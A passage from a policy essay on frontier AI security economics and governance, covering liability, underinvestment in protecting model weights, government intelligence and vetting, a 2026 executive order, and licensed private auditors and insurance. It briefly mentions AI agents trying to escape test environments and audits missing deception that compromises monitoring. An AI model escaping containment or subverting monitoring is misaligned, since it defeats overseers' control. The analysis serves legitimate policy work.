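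In the AI example, under the same proportions, a developer with $30 billion in assets that faced $100 billion in damages would spend about $675 million on security, roughly half of what society needs, and leave a 2.6% risk. This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the law required the full $1.31 billion of security. A developer with $30 billion in assets would avoid liability by spending that amount, and the saving from spending less would not justify the risk of losing all its assets. On these numbers, any developer with more than $25 billion would comply, even though $25 billion would cover only a quarter of the damage. Varian reached a related conclusion about systems that depend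 on their weakest part, for which strict liability is generally not enough but a negligence rule can work.

Under a negligence rule, courts must decide how much care is enough, and they have no agreed security standard for frontier AI. They would also have to trace the harm to a particular theft. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag held the bomb that destroyed Pan Am 103. Tracing a cyberattack to a stolen model could be harder, and a court might not hold the developer liable for a thief's crimes. Insurance could let a company cover larger damages, but only if insurers can tell how careful the company is.

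Limited assets matter less for a developer worth more than a trillion dollars than for a new company with a comparable model. But the larger developer's market value depends mostly on future profits rather than cash it already has. A disaster that led to enormous claims could destroy those profits just when the victims needed payment.

### Security that customers cannot see

A company might still invest in security if customers would pay more for a safer product, but customers first have to be able to recognise one.

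Anderson borrowed an example from the used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers would then offer at most $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and buyers lower their offers to $1,000. The good cars disappear from the market even though some buyers would have paid for them. Anderson and Moore find aspects of the same problem in many software markets.

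AI customers can compare the speed, price and quality of models' answers within an afternoon, but they cannot see how many employees have access to the weights or whether a test environment would contain an AI agent that tried to escape. A developer that spends an extra $1 billion on these protections must ask customers to trust its claims about them, and a careless competitor can make the same claims without spending the money.

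Certificates help if customers can trust them, which depends on who pays for the assessment. Anderson contrasted an older American scheme, in which the organisation relying on a product evaluated it, with the later Common Criteria scheme, in which the seller paid a commercial laboratory to evaluate it. A laboratory that wants more work from the seller has a reason to be lenient.

Better information would not solve the whole problem, because customers who could see a developer's security perfectly would still pay mainly for the part that protected them. Anderson reports Varian's observation that computer owners might happily spend $100 to protect their own machines but are unlikely to spend even $1 to prevent criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

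### Sharing the cost

Cheaper security would reduce some of these problems. Brundage argues that developers should not each have to work out expensive protections alone. Governments and philanthropists could pay for research, companies could publish what they learn, and everyone could use the results.

Brundage would concentrate on model weights, which are easier to protect than research ideas because the files are very large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers only need to send a model questions and receive answers.

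Brundage gives two examples of work worth sharing. The first is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data protected while a chip is using it. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the available versions could not yet handle full-size models in everyday use, and suggested research grants, tax credits and a preference in government contracts to speed progress. The second is free, well-documented software that lets employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

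The illustrative formula can show why companies may not pay for such work themselves. Suppose a $400 million research project would double the protection each dollar buys. A developer facing a $5 billion loss would then spend $174 million on security instead of $216 million, and its risk would fall from 6.3% to 4.5%. Together, the lower spending and lower risk would save it about $135 million, so it would not fund the project alone. Five such developers would save about $675 million in total, but each would prefer that the others pay. An industry group could collect the money if enough of them agreed. A government could fund the project without waiting for them to agree, and people outside the companies would also benefit from the lower risk.

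Cheaper security leaves the incentives unchanged. In this example, the developer accepts less risk, but the best level for society also falls, so the developer's risk is still about 4.5 times as high. Even so, the developer becomes safer without anyone ordering it to, which makes shared research easier to support for people who distrust regulators.

### What the formulas leave out

Gordon and Loeb warned that their formula was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. They also assumed that a company can buy security in small amounts, but a data centre that can resist a leading state may require a large investment before it gains any of that protection. On the illustrative numbers, the developer with $5 billion to lose would buy no extra security if the fixed cost were more than about $470 million, although society would still benefit at a fixed cost of up to $17 billion. The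 gap between the company's interest and the public's may therefore be widest for the most ambitious protections.

The formulas also leave out the benefits of AI that the developer does not receive. If a model helps scientists find a medicine, patients gain much more than the developer earns from the scientists' subscription. Security that delays such a model harms the public in a way that does not appear in the company's accounts, and a government that counted only the harm from theft would require too much security.

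Attackers also respond to defences, whereas Gordon and Loeb held the threat fixed. In Varian's simple contest between an attacker and a defender, the outcome depends on how much each side values winning relative to the cost of its effort. The attacker gives up if the defender has the advantage, but if the attacker has it, the defender must do everything it can and still faces an attack. A state that wants a model for military use may be willing to spend far more on stealing it than the developer would spend on protecting it.

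Defenders also have to find far more weaknesses than attackers do. In 2001, Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, an attacker who can test it for 1,000 hours a year, and a defender who can test it for 10 million hours. After a year the attacker has found one bug and the defender 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. AI systems that search for bugs speed up both sides and may have shifted the balance since then, but defenders still have to find many more bugs than attackers do.

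A company may rationally stop defending itself against a strong enough attacker. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. For one set of values, extra spending was worthwhile only if the attacker's chance of success without it was between roughly 10% and 70%. A developer as pessimistic as some of RAND's experts about stopping the most capable states could decide to defend itself against criminals and leave defense against those states to somebody else.

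No company can buy protection against every attacker, however much it spends. Suppose that 5 of the 20 percentage points of risk in the example come from an attacker no company can stop. Even a developer that counted all $100 billion of society's losses would then spend about $1.12 billion and still face a 6.2% risk. That is almost the risk the self-interested developer accepted in the first example, where spending could reduce all of the risk. Better incentives alone cannot remove the 5 points from that attacker.

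Gekker and colleagues concluded that AI companies face threats from states that no company can address alone. They recommended that governments share classified intelligence about attackers and invest in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. They also consulted leaders from industry, government and civil society, who gave their highest rating for importance to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. A company can make theft harder but cannot threaten a foreign government with sanctions or retaliation.

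## What governments can do for security that companies cannot

Governments can intercept a foreign spy agency's messages, check job applicants against intelligence files, and force AI developers to report break-ins. A company can do none of these things, so there would be a case for public participation in frontier AI security even if developers cared as much about other people's losses as their own. A separate argument is that elected governments should make some decisions about powerful models, even if a company would make them more skilfully.

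### Intelligence and staff vetting

A company can see attacks on its own network, but an intelligence agency may also see the attacker's side, for example by reading a hacking group's messages while the group plans to approach an AI company's staff. The agency then has to turn what it knows into a warning the company can use, such as a list of internet addresses to block, without revealing how it found out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that some intelligence will be too sensitive to share for this reason. Even then, agencies can teach companies what they have learned from running their own secure facilities.

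Companies also have information that the government needs. A developer may be the first to notice a new method of attack, but may not want rivals or customers to hear that it worked. Finance, energy and health care companies use information sharing and analysis centres, which pass on members' reports under agreed rules. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar centre for AI. They found that the Frontier Model Forum helps some leading developers coordinate, but that its membership is incomplete and its members share too little security detail. The industry could run such a centre itself, but only a government can add classified intelligence or protect members from antitrust and liability claims over what they report.

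Governments can also investigate people more thoroughly than employers can. A commercial background check usually covers an applicant's criminal record and past jobs. An investigation for a US security clearance also covers finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph. Investigators look for anything a foreign agency could exploit, such as a large debt. Applicants who lie to them can lose the job and face legal consequences.

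Spies have already got into technology companies. North Korean operatives obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for China's benefit. Stricter identity checks might have stopped the North Koreans. Employees who turn to theft after joining are harder to catch, so clearance programmes also re-examine people periodically.

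The government could grant formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could run only the most relevant checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict vetting could slow research and put off talented people. Applicants would also have to give the state very personal information to get a private-sector job.

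### Testing and secure sites

Outside firms such as Irregular already test developers' defences by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming, but private firms lack some of the tools that a leading state's hackers use. The NSA and similar agencies have such tools, and know from intelligence which methods other states prefer. If a developer consented, an agency team could try to steal the developer's model weights and then explain which defences failed. The agency would risk exposing its methods, and the developer would be showing government hackers how its defences work.

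Governments can also use secret knowledge to test models. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is classified. CSET reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CAISI and the US national laboratories have used classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks.

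CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not give the institute the power to delay a release.

Some developers might want to work at government sites. The Department of Energy already guards nuclear material and secret research, and Gekker and colleagues suggest using its facilities and expertise to protect frontier AI. They estimate that private investment could get companies to SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two or three years, but that SL5, which needs the government's help, would take at least five years.

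A developer could train a model at a guarded site or store an unreleased one there. But the government's experience with isolated networks helps least with the models that companies earn money from, because those models have to be connected to millions of customers. CSET considers protecting such a model from a state a difficult technical challenge.

### Deterrence, money and compulsory disclosure

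Deterrence can complement better defences by making other states less likely to attempt a theft. A government might warn that stealing an American model would lead to sanctions, which a foreign state would have to weigh against the benefits of the theft. Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed secret strategy for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning that would leave the government free to choose its response. No US office is currently responsible for producing such a strategy.

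Deterrence has several weaknesses. The US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but finds it harder to prove this in public, so the accused state can deny it. A public warning also reveals to other states which assets the United States values most. A state that expects a stolen model to give it a military advantage might be willing to accept sanctions. Diplomacy could complement deterrence, since governments can negotiate limits on theft and sabotage with each other, and a company cannot make promises on a country's behalf.

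Money is a less distinctive contribution, because the largest developers have plenty, even if they would rather not spend it on shared defences. But a government can plan further ahead than a company. Gekker and colleagues note that contracts in public-private partnerships often last more than twenty years. A government can also promise to buy from companies that reach a given security level, which gives companies a commercial reason to reach it.

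A developer may hide a break-in to protect its reputation, or a new capability to keep its lead. Legislatures can require every developer to report such information, punish false reports and protect employees who expose them. CSET recommends publishing how companies manage risks and who has access to models with strong hacking abilities, and sending more sensitive information to a government agency.

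Officials would still have to decide what to keep secret. If a developer reports that its model can break into a common type of server, publishing the report would warn the servers' owners but also alert criminals to the weakness. If the report stayed secret, the owners would depend on the agency to warn them.

### How experts ranked these tasks

Gekker and colleagues asked experts to compare these tasks with many others in AI security. They invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five: a US official, a British official, someone from industry and two people from nonprofits. The interviews helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects.

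Fourteen experts then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much work each project would need, and researchers counted how many serious efforts already existed.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted them from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

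average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The table shows scores for four tasks that depend on government and for an online library of security advice, which anyone could set up.

| Project | Importance | Rank by importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence sharing with AI companies | 46.75 | 2 | 0.14 |
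| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Government-supported background checks | 24.20 | Outside the top 10 | 0.48 |
| Online library of security advice | 8.75 | Outside the top 10 | 2.29 |

The exact order at the top means little, because if one of a project's 14 raters changed a 4 to a 5, its score would rise by more than six points, far more than the gap between first and second place. The experts also disagreed more about deterrence than about intelligence sharing. It is clearer that the government tasks tended to score high on importance and low on cost-effectiveness. The library scored about 13 times as high as deterrence on cost-effectiveness, even though the experts considered it much less important.

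Irregular, which stood to gain from some of the recommendations, also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Three of the authors work for Irregular, and two of them co-founded it and own shares in it. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers read these disclosures and then check the paper for bias. Irregular does not sell deterrence, so its interests probably don't explain that result. They are a better reason for caution about partnerships and red-teaming, which match its services. The organisers also found participants through professional networks, which may have favoured people who already shared their concerns.

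### The executive order of June 2026

The US government took up a few of these tasks on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes it as a response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software weaknesses much faster than people.

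The order directs agencies to design a voluntary process for testing models:

1. A developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

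The 30 days therefore come before the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Officials and reporters disagree about how much the administration weakened the order before Trump signed it. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access. Sacks welcomed the shorter period because developers could comply without delaying their releases. But FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators the only change was to cut the deadline for setting up a clearinghouse from 90 days to 30. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the final text nearly identical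 to a draft leaked on 22 May. That suggests few late changes, though even one changed number could matter a great deal.

Sacks also said the process was meant only for models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not for every new version. The order lets the NSA set that threshold, and outsiders cannot check where it is because the benchmark is classified.

Agencies have carried out several parts of the order:

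| Measure | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Binding cybersecurity instructions for civilian federal agencies | 2 July | CISA issued a directive on 10 June |
| Clearinghouse for software weaknesses | 2 July | The White House launched it on 14 July |
| Voluntary framework for access to models | 1 August | The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by the following month |

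*Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, from Biometric Update, calls CISA's directive the clearest enforceable measure a civilian agency has issued since the order. The directive changes how federal agencies decide which weaknesses to deal with first, but it does not apply to AI developers.

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is meant to handle the growing number of software weaknesses that AI tools find. Several people may report the same weakness, and some reports are wrong. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle's software, launched in August, checks reports and removes duplicates. Valid reports then go to CISA's existing system for coordinating disclosure.

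Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration had not said which agency would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritising weaknesses, using existing authorities and resources. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

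Companies may also hesitate to share information if it could be used against them. A 2015 law gives them some protection, but at the time of the launch Congress had authorised it only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

The order leaves most of the government's special powers unused. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not instruct developers on how to protect their model weights, offer them staff vetting or secure sites, or threaten states that steal models. It does use the power to prosecute, which no company has, by directing the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

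### Who should decide who gets a powerful model

The argument from legitimacy is about who has the right to make a decision, not who has the skills or information to make it well. Its supporters believe that people who bear the consequences of a decision should have some control over whoever makes it. Voters can replace a government but not the chief executive of an AI company.

Anthropic made such a decision in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It judged Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the group from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on 2 June. Organisations outside the group faced the same attackers but had to wait to search their systems with one of the best tools available.

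The first participants had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. It is unclear how much the head start helped. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which defenders must do before they can fix them. The project also influenced policy. Mondaq credits the release of Mythos and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI.

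Several critics object to companies making such decisions. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society should accept. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, replies to advocates of self-regulation that the United States has successfully regulated dangerous technologies before, including railroads and nuclear energy. Both were responding to Amodei's later proposal to slow AI development, but their objection also applies to one company choosing who receives a powerful hacking tool.

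Anthropic's supporters can reply that no public body was ready to choose who should get early access. In April the government had no agreed process for making that decision and no clearinghouse for the flaws that participants would find. If Anthropic had waited for both, organisations would have had months less to fix their software. Even the June order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to Mondaq.

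The government was partly responsible for being unprepared. Senator Mark Warner accused the administration of dismantling information-sharing programmes and the agency that protects critical infrastructure, then belatedly discovering that it needed to rebuild them. The lack of a public process may excuse a company that acts in an emergency, but it is a weak reason to let the company keep deciding. The government can also take a very long time to get ready. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the example of black lung, a coal miners' disease known in the mid-19th century. Federal oversight of its cause, coal dust, began only in 1969.

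OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as Trump's order, states that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, rather than private companies acting alone. OpenAI also acknowledges that no company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, secure computing or ability to coordinate with other countries.

OpenAI proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and give it more money, easier hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI has enough expertise, the law would require it to test the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

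The Los Angeles Times suspects that AI companies accept regulation only when they have designed it, and notes that Altman has since called for a "lighter touch". OpenAI's plan does leave the final decision on a release to the developer, which is hard to reconcile with its statement about democratic control. But the plan would also require OpenAI to secure its unreleased weights and report unauthorised access to sensitive ones, and the company would face penalties for breaking the rules.

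Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which he co-wrote for Brookings in 2024, called for enforceable safety standards that apply to everyone. It warned that without them, some companies would cut corners and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences.

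One argument for common rules is that companies may have incentives to cut corners, and another is that companies cannot impose rules on each other. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September accord, and the six companies that did could not require them to. A government can bind companies that refuse to agree, and voters can hold it responsible for the rules.

Government involvement does not by itself make a decision legitimate. If officials and a developer privately choose who receives a model, without publishing their criteria, voters cannot tell whether the choice was fair. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Warner both worried that the administration could use model testing to put political pressure on companies. The people who run a hospital in another country cannot vote in American elections, so the White House is no more accountable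 to them than Anthropic is.

Early access can be granted legitimately without officials handling every decision. A law could set the criteria, require the developer to publish its reasons and let organisations appeal if the developer rejected them. The developer would still choose the recipients, but under rules that the public could change.

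## Private auditors under public rules, and state control of development

A government can set rules for AI developers without having officials inspect every company. Supporters of licensed auditing want the state to decide what developers must achieve and to license private bodies to check whether they achieve it. Others believe that no private company should control a frontier model, either because it cannot keep a hostile state out or because nobody should trust it with so much power.

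### How licensed auditing would work

The most ambitious version comes from Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They outlined it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023):

1. The government sets outcomes. In banking, for example, it might set a minimum level of access to credit for consumers.
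2. It licenses private regulators, which turn the outcomes into technical requirements.
3. Each company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcomes, and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fail.

The government might require frontier AI developers to keep criminal syndicates from copying their model weights, and private regulators would work out how to test whether developers meet that requirement. The regulators could compete to find cheaper methods. Hadfield and Clark argue that they would not compete by accepting weaker security, because regulators that did so would lose their licences.

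Later proposals are closer to auditing. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (2026), want the government to license several "independent verification organizations", which would design and run their own tests of developers' systems. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea. He and Hadfield argue that governments lack technical knowledge, while companies lack the democratic authority to decide which risks society should accept. Licensing would combine the verifiers' knowledge with the government's authority. The United States already regulates stockbrokers this way, through FINRA, a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

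States have begun to try private auditing under public rules. Fathom (2026) announced in May that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot. In September, California created a voluntary state credential for verifiers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a larger reward for joining. If a licensed private body certified a developer, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This would remove some of the legal pressure on developers to spend more on security, so the public would be better off only if certification required at least as much care as the threat of lawsuits did.

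The political case for private verifiers became more prominent after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos made a hands-off approach unlikely to work. He still favoured light regulation and opposed a licensing agency like the one that approves medicines, arguing that AI poses too many kinds of risk for one agency to handle and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. Instead, he wanted a national transparency law, more money for CAISI's national-security testing, and a network of private organisations to inspect the largest developers.

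### What auditors would see, and what would follow

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and 47 co-authors, including Ball, propose that private auditors carry out the audits because they can pay higher salaries than government agencies and adapt faster. The government would set minimum standards for auditors' competence and independence, supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. This division would also spread power, since an administration that wanted to harass a company could not simply send its own auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from the proposal.

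They propose four levels of assurance, which measure how much confidence an audit justifies rather than how secure a company is:

| Level | What auditors do | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test a system for several weeks and largely trust the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2 | Gather direct evidence for months | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
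| AAL-3 | Monitor the whole company continuously for years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Add surprise inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

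A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than money. Even several million dollars a year is small next to the $216 million that the developer in the earlier example spent on security. But Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. According to a Korea Times opinion article, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), accounting firms know how to check a company against written standards but have yet to build expertise in frontier models into their methods. The article says that specialist AI laboratories have that expertise, but that they mostly test models and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit.

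Auditors would also need access that most outside testers lack. At a minimum, they would send a model large numbers of questions. For a more thorough audit, they would test a version without safeguards, read incident reports and records of computing use, interview staff, and perhaps examine the model weights. Giving more people such access also increases the risk of theft. Auditors could reduce that risk by working at the company's offices on monitored devices, or by using software that lets them run tests without seeing the weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

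An audit is more conclusive when it finds a weakness than when it finds none. If hired hackers break into a developer's network, real attackers with similar skills probably could too, but a foreign intelligence agency might still succeed where the hired hackers fail. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to require government involvement, partly for access to national security information. Private auditors could therefore check protection against criminals fairly well, but would need the government's help to judge protection against foreign states.

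The proposals differ most in what they would do about a bad finding:

| Proposal | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|
| *Regulatory Markets* | The private regulator can penalise it |
| *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* | It can lose its protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| Hadfield and Freedman | It may lose legal advantages, cheaper insurance and contracts |
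| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Its board gets the full report, and in some cases so do regulators |

Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors before the auditor finished the report, and they want a summary made public. If a company refused access without a good reason, they say, the auditor should assume the worst. They suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, but acknowledge that some developers don't sell to governments. A developer with little need for contracts, cheap insurance or legal protection could ignore an unfavorable report unless a law gave someone the power to act on it.

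### Auditors who depend on their clients

Critics of private auditing object that companies will hire lenient auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's registry of AI auditors, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Even if the contract promises payment whatever the result, evaluators may hope for more work, as may the laboratories that evaluate software for its sellers.

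The best-known failure of private auditing comes from finance. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing both incomes if it objected to Enron's accounts, and it was auditing arrangements it had helped design. Congress responded by limiting such consulting and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Its inspectors have since repeatedly criticised auditors for following checklists mechanically and paying too little attention to detail.

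Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), offers a closer comparison with credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to assess bundles of loans. If an agency refused to give a bundle the highest rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The government had certified the agencies, just as it would license AI verifiers. But the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. Scholl adds that FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange failed.

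This is a serious problem for Hadfield and Clark's claim that licensing would stop regulators from competing on leniency. The government can revoke a licence for bad outcomes only if it can observe them, and thefts of frontier models are rare and may stay secret. Suppose a private regulator oversees the five developers from the earlier example. If it is lax and each developer has a 6.3% risk of theft, there is still a 72% chance that no theft occurs. If it is strict and each developer's risk is 1.4%, that chance is 93%. Officials who looked only at the number of thefts would often be unable to tell a lax regulator from a strict one.

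They could learn much more by inspecting the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke auditors' credentials and might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To make capture by industry or government less likely, it would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members.

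Other remedies would weaken the financial tie between auditors and developers. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit. Financial auditors also face limits on how much of their income can come from one client, typically 10% or 15%. That rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a specialist auditor might not find enough clients among the few frontier developers.

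The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor. A regulator could run a fund, the industry could pay a levy, or insurers or large customers could hire auditors. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about how well these arrangements work and did not recommend one, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A levy seems especially promising because developers would still pay for audits, but no developer could punish an auditor by withholding its fee. This would work only if developers could not choose their auditors either.

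Even with these remedies, the government would need its own experts. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX aircraft, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from managers. Licensed AI auditors would be more independent than Boeing's own staff, but officials who didn't understand their work could still approve whatever the auditors wrote. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models competition between private regulators, also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy those regulators.

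### Insurance as a regulator

An insurer that pays for an AI developer's failures has a direct interest in how careful the developer is. It can hire an auditor, charge a careless developer more and refuse to cover the worst risks. Supporters of insurance also hope that premiums would give the public a regularly updated estimate of how dangerous a developer's systems are.

The earlier example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the law made the developer liable for the full $100 billion loss from a theft and required it to insure against that amount. At a 6.3% risk of theft, the insurer would expect to pay $6.3 billion. If the developer spent another $1.1 billion on security and an auditor confirmed that the risk had fallen to 1.4%, the insurer would expect to pay $1.4 billion. If the premium fell by the same $4.9 billion, the developer would save more than it had spent. Compulsory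 insurance would also address the problem that a developer cannot lose more than it owns.

But insurers only charge for losses they may have to cover. Hadfield and Freedman therefore argue that governments must first establish who is liable. If a foreign intelligence agency secretly steals a model and nobody can trace the harm, nobody may ever file a claim. Insurers also need data about past losses, and might refuse to cover a disaster large enough to bankrupt them. Some have started to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think that insurance is better suited to ordinary failures of AI products than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. If they are right, insurance would help least against theft by states, where the gap between private and public losses may be largest.

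### People who want the state in charge

Auditors can tell the government that a developer's defences are too weak, but they cannot provide the developer with the capabilities of an intelligence agency. Supporters of state control argue that the government should direct development or own the companies.

Some advocates of state control care most about who holds the power. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on certain companies, payable in shares (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares, vote on company decisions, appoint board members and pay dividends to citizens. The fund could press for better security, although the plan is also a way to share AI wealth.

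Others want the state to win a race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the government might do this without buying AI companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the supply of essential materials. If the government took most of the available computing power, private companies could no longer train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

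Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but describes how to make one safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to stop the training of a new model. Staff could report concerns through protected channels, and the project would have to show at set checkpoints that it was safe to continue. Its leaders would also have to be willing to abandon the race. That would be difficult in a project founded to win the race, because competition between countries creates the same pressure to neglect security as competition between companies.

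In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually make agreements with adversaries. Governments would encourage participation by controlling access to advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that this is feasible because many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has at least six manufacturers.

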